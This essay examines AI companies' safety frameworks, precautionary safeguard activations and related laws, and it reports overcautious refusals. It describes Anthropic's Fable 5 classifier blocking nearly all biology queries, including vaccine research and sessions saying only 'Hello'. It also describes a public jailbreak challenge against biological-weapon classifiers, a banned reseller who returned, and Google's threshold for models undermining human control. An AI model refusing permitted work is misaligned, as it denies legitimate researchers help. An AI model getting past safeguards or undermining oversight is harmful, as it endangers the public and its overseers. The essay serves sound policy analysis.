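Google DeepMind builds its framework around critical capability levels, which correspond to the thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI. A model reaches the level for CBRN weapons if it could help people with low to medium resources in a way that adds to expected harm on a severe scale. Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level, meant to be triggered if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment.

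After an alert, Google must examine how close the model is to the critical level, with inside and outside experts as needed, and draw up a response plan. Most plans involve applying safeguards, but if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. If the assessment indicates that the model has not reached any critical level, Google deems its risk acceptable. An unclear result therefore leads to more analysis, and Google uses its judgment to decide whether to apply safeguards. Its policy has no general default like Anthropic's, although Google DeepMind (2025) said that it applies some safeguards before models reach critical levels.

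The one exception is outside biology, in Google's level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level if its reasoning is good enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Because the definition includes this doubt, a model can cross the threshold just because Google has failed to show that it is safe.

Google has used its alerts in much the way Anthropic used ASL-3. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert threshold, without establishing that the model had reached the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and Google kept its safeguards active, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document from February 2026. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president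 of responsibility, said in July 2026 that the company would not launch a model that reached a critical level without appropriate safeguards, and that this level had not yet been reached (Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026)).

A company that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can also restrict who uses it. Google's framework allows a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, without a full capability assessment if Google would accept the remaining risk even if the model had crossed a threshold. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, it gave access only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to keep the model from hackers, as eNCA reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

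In April 2026 Google added tracked capability levels below its critical ones. The tracked CBRN level covers a material risk of attacks that do "significant but not severe harm". This looks like the intermediate level that critics wanted, though it is still hard to prove that a model has crossed it, because Google defines it by an end result and not by a measurement. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also found the line between significant and severe harm unclear. Google leaves decisions to "the appropriate governance function", which its section on governance doesn't name.

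### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks as of December 2025. Amazon's framework comes closest to requiring proof that a model is dangerous. Under it, the development team applies safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a critical threshold, so an unclear result does not trigger them.

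Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios it had identified. This test is hard to meet because help that an attacker could get elsewhere does not count. Meta would stop developing a model that it judged to have reached the critical level if it could not reduce the risk. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a leadership team made release decisions and could ask for more tests if it was not satisfied.

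Microsoft sorted models into low, medium, high and critical risk using qualitative descriptions, which it preferred for their flexibility while the science is young. A model reached medium if it gave some help to an expert working on a known weapon. A graded scale lets evaluators record partial evidence without assigning the highest risk level, but they must still choose a level when the evidence is unclear. Microsoft's executive officers, or people they appoint, make the final decision.

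xAI relied more on numbers, with quantitative thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize". A number settles whether a model passed, but not whether the benchmark measures the danger, and the word "may" leaves xAI free to set the result aside. Such wording is common. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies used phrases like "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final say or a veto.

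### What the law requires

California's SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law doesn't specify what a company must do when it can't determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that depends on the company's framework. If the framework makes safeguards the default in cases of doubt, ignoring the default can break the law. If it requires safeguards only after evaluations demonstrate danger, there is nothing to enforce in an unclear case. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Companies that want to limit their legal risk therefore have some reason to keep their commitments vague.

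New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also focuses on published safety protocols, and it requires companies to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The bill that legislators passed in June went further. It would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their own policies promised. Hochul and the legislators then agreed on amendments that brought the law close to California's.

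The European Union comes closest to directly regulating uncertainty about a model's risk. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show compliance by signing and following a Code of Practice. Under the Code, a company must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin to account for the limits of its tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that may fail. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable with that margin included. The Code therefore requires companies to act under uncertainty, but they still choose the tiers and the size of the margin.

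Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate matters most for unclear cases, because it lets the Commission check for itself a company's finding that a model has not crossed a threshold.

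## Do these decisions show that safety frameworks work?

Lawmakers in California, New York and Europe have built on the frameworks that companies wrote for themselves, so it matters a great deal whether those frameworks work. People usually cite the precautionary activations of 2025 as evidence that they do. That evidence is convincing only if the protections were in place early enough, actually prevent misuse, and bring benefits that outweigh the burden on legitimate users. The companies must also be willing to take the same precaution again when they have something to lose by it.

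### Were the protections ready in time?

When Anthropic published version 3.0 of the RSP in February 2026, it wrote that it had meant the policy to make safeguards a condition of launching a model, so that a growing company would work on them sooner. It said this had happened, and that it had built increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with ASL-3. Anthropic is judging its own policy, and nobody can observe how it would have behaved without one. But the sequence of events fits its account, since it began preparing before it had test results for Opus 4 and released the model with the classifiers running.

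Teran praised OpenAI's choice in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. She called it essential to take such precautions without waiting for definitive evidence. She also wrote that the real test would be how the protections performed over the following months, and asked how well they would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would catch someone who got through.

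Both companies applied stronger safeguards to their new models, but many people kept using older ones. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into requests from the summer of 2025, most of which, according to OpenAI, concerned poisons. The requests show that people were already seeking this information, but they provide little evidence about the new safeguards because ChatGPT ran for much of that summer on models that OpenAI had rated below High.

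### How hard the classifiers are to beat

The main evidence that the classifiers work comes from a public challenge described in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Participants tried to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight. Those four spent an average of about 50 hours, and each took at least an estimated 33. The extracted answers were usually less detailed than an unprotected model's, though partly because participants moved on once they had a passing score.

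That is about 1% of a group who had already shown some skill, and more than a working week for each success. But the challenge tested earlier classifiers. Those on Opus 4 were smaller and tuned to block fewer legitimate requests, and Anthropic warned that they might be easier to beat. Four successes also matter if one of the four people publishes the method. Anthropic therefore paid up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for them.

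Anthropic also had to decide what counted as success. The RSP required protections robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that others could reasonably read the standard more strictly. It offered less protection where an attacker needs only a little help. Anthropic's reading is sensible, since no filter stops everything, but the same company wrote the standard, interpreted it and found that it had complied.

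Some biosecurity experts think chatbot safeguards are weak. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, considered the safeguards the company added afterwards insufficient, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Cassidy Nelson of the Center for Long-Term Resilience compared guardrails to "a flimsy wooden fence", as quoted in Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'*. Neither singled out the classifiers activated in 2025, and neither comment is a measurement, but their comments suggest that the industry has not solved the problem.

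### Eleven months with the classifiers off

The most damaging evidence came from Anthropic's own August 2026 Risk Report. The company disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic the classifiers would have flagged.

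In May 2025 Anthropic said it manually vetted the users it exempted from the classifiers. But outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers its CB-1 threshold covers. It thought such an attacker could probably have been hired as a contractor before April 2026. That would have been an alternative to spending 50 hours trying to get past the classifiers.

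Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62, plus 30 randomly chosen testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or harmful ends. This review would have missed any misuse that Sonnet 5 did not flag. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but that the company now had more reason to suspect similar undiscovered problems.

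The gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic published its first Risk Report and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The Next Web reported that Anthropic has since raised its rating for that period to low. So a sound decision about Opus 4 did not ensure that the safeguards covered everyone with access to the model, and Anthropic missed the gap in its first company-wide assessment. In the framework's favour, the public knows about the gap because version 3 of the RSP requires Anthropic to publish these reports.

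### Five cases from September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the source of the September news about scientists and possible weapons work, describes a real case in which a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The block led Anthropic to investigate, and it found a service reselling access to its models to dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and began sending biology requests to other companies' more permissive models.

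Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers kept this work on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models, and Anthropic judged that their help was mostly clerical. This is the best field evidence that precautionary activation did some good, because it limited a user with worrying plans to less capable models. It also makes it more important that Anthropic was right in 2025 to find Sonnet 4 safely below the threshold, because the arrangement protects people only if the less protected models really are weak.

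In the other three cases the classifiers let most of the work through, as intended, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on how poxviruses disable the immune system. Two researchers used Claude to catalogue or redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It banned the toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, which it could do without deciding what the research was for.

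When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A classifier broad enough to block the few worrying ones would also have blocked many of the others. Anthropic concluded that in such areas a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that the company should offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has verified.

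### What the safeguards cost researchers

Anthropic tried the broad approach with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch and passed them to a less capable model. The alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while Anthropic refined the classifier.

Independent testers measured the effect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed over about 8% of the tasks in the firm's general index, most of them science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These benchmark results don't measure how often the classifier wrongly blocked real researchers' requests, although test questions of this sort are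 mostly harmless.

Users complained at once. Silicon Canals reported that the safeguards blocked questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. It also reported that a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, found that the classifier fired on sessions containing only the word "Hello". *When AI Safety Blocks Vaccine Research*, a researcher's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes safeguards hindering work on vaccine design and asks whether models could learn to recognise good intentions. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded that the safeguards had been too strict, according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*.

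In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its tests. If the new version still blocks the requests it should, at least that share of the earlier blocks was unnecessary by Anthropic's own later standard. Students, patients and doctors gained most. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

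Better classifiers may not help these professionals much. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark of dangerous and permissible biology prompts built by SecureBio, which also tested OpenAI's models. Models that refused more of the dangerous prompts also refused more of the permissible ones, mostly those closely related to dangerous knowledge. SecureBio thought that defining the line between the two more clearly could ease the problem. Until someone does, refusals of permissible prompts will especially hinder people who study dangerous pathogens, including those who want to defend against them.

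Companies mainly respond by offering vetted access, which has limits. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges "high friction for some researchers", and the programme is open only to select institutions with OpenAI service agreements. After Fable 5's launch, Anthropic told users only that it planned to consider ways to allow biology research that could be used for good or harm, though it has since opened a verification programme for life scientists. A university with a contracts office can manage such a process more easily than a small laboratory. Vetting also makes protection depend less on the classifier and more on checking users, and such checks failed on Anthropic's feedback platforms.

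### The promise to define ASL-4

Whether a company would accept such costs again depends partly on how it treats its promises. On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused it of dropping one. In its first RSP, in September 2023, Anthropic had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that the next safeguards would be worked out before they were needed. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 without having fully defined ASL-4.

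Because the activation was precautionary, whether Anthropic had "reached" ASL-3 depends on the definition used. In 2023, ASL-3 meant a level of risk, so a company that merely could not rule out that level could say it had not reached it and did not yet have to keep the promise. By October 2024, Anthropic had redefined the levels as sets of protections, and in that sense it reached ASL-3 when it switched the protections on.

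Anthropic described the activation as precautionary and provisional but did not defend itself on those grounds. Its spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had replaced it. After publication, the company added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered detailed "warning sign" tests. It added that Anthropic's main version history did not clearly flag the change, although a marked-up document linked from the page discussed it.

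The defence that the activation was only a precaution would have been weak in any case. Anthropic's rule was to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, and a company that takes credit for doing so can't reasonably avoid the duties that come with crossing it. On the evidence Obsolete gives, Anthropic did not break the policy in force in May 2025. It had withdrawn an earlier promise seven months before that promise would have taken effect. People who had relied on the 2023 text had reason to feel let down, and Anthropic never provided the full definition of ASL-4.

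### Version 3 and the "zone of ambiguity"

In February 2026 Anthropic said it had expected that crossing a threshold would let it show other companies and governments that a danger had arrived, and so persuade them to act too. Instead, it said, its models ended up in a "zone of ambiguity", where its tests could not establish whether the risk was low or high. Anthropic had applied safeguards anyway, but admitted that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

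A company can activate safeguards on its own suspicion, but "we cannot rule it out" gives a competitor or a government little reason to accept burdens of its own. This is an important limit on precautionary activation because users can take blocked requests to a rival's model, as the virologists' service did.

Anthropic said it had met ASL-3 at reasonable cost but might be unable to reach higher levels alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do, including keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends for the industry. It also drops the language that implied Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low.

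Williams and Freund gave their own views of the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They thought that losing the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and noted that earlier versions let it relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. Their view grew more favourable as they studied the new policy. They preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep, and valued the new Risk Reports, though Anthropic still largely judges itself.

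They also relayed one of Anthropic's reasons for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. Anthropic was in effect admitting that a strict rule can bias the measurements used to apply it.

### When precaution is expensive

The 2025 activations are weak evidence of how a company would behave under that pressure. Precaution is easy when the safeguards are ready, as they were for Opus 4. It would be a harder test if a company wanted to sell a model that it could not show to be safe and did not yet know how to safeguard.

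Fable 5 came closer to meeting that test. Anthropic launched on schedule with a crude classifier and let biologists bear the burden. But it also accepted angry customers and bad reviews, which it could have avoided by claiming that narrower filters were enough. OpenAI's pause in some internal work on Astra in August 2026, over cyberattacks, also suggests that a company will sometimes give something up.

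Anthropic's change to its threshold for novel weapons weakens the case that safety frameworks work. The Next Web reported that the old threshold covered a model that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic thought its models might give such attackers significant help, so it could hardly have classified them as below the old threshold. The new definition may be better, and Anthropic restricted Fable 5 anyway. But a company that can change a threshold as its models approach it has not shown that the threshold would limit what the company does.

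### Hype or understatement?

A more cynical interpretation is that the warnings are advertising. Calling a model possibly dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may impress customers and investors. Strict rules on dangerous models would also be easier for large companies to meet than for small ones. WDBO noted that Anthropic published its September misuse report while it was planning to sell shares to the public.

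Doubts about the biological risk make this suspicion more plausible. Pearl's article on the ChatGPT requests includes the view that for now "reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models". According to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, bioweapons expert Jens Kuhn said that experienced actors find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make one. If these views are right, the companies may have overstated the danger, though they may have done so sincerely.

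Anthropic wrote that it had hoped to use evidence from the thresholds to urge governments to act, which gives some support to the charge that it was pursuing a regulatory strategy. But if it had wanted to frighten legislators, it would have done better to announce that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it did not know whether the model had, and later complained that this uncertainty had weakened its case.

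The incentive to understate danger is at least as strong. A finding that a model is dangerous can delay a launch, drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. Even the share sale creates incentives both to overstate danger and to understate it, because investors may like a powerful model and dislike a report of its misuse.

Some evidence would help distinguish these motives. We would expect a company that exaggerates danger for effect to prefer safeguards its paying customers barely notice, and to keep a frightening label after good tests have undermined it. We would expect a company that hides danger to raise its thresholds as models approach them, and to find models safe most often when its safeguards are not ready. Comparing the estimates staff recorded before a launch with what the company then published would reveal bias in either direction. So would reports from outside testers who had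 access to the model without safeguards and did not need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's Risk Reports, which could provide some of this evidence. Zvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.
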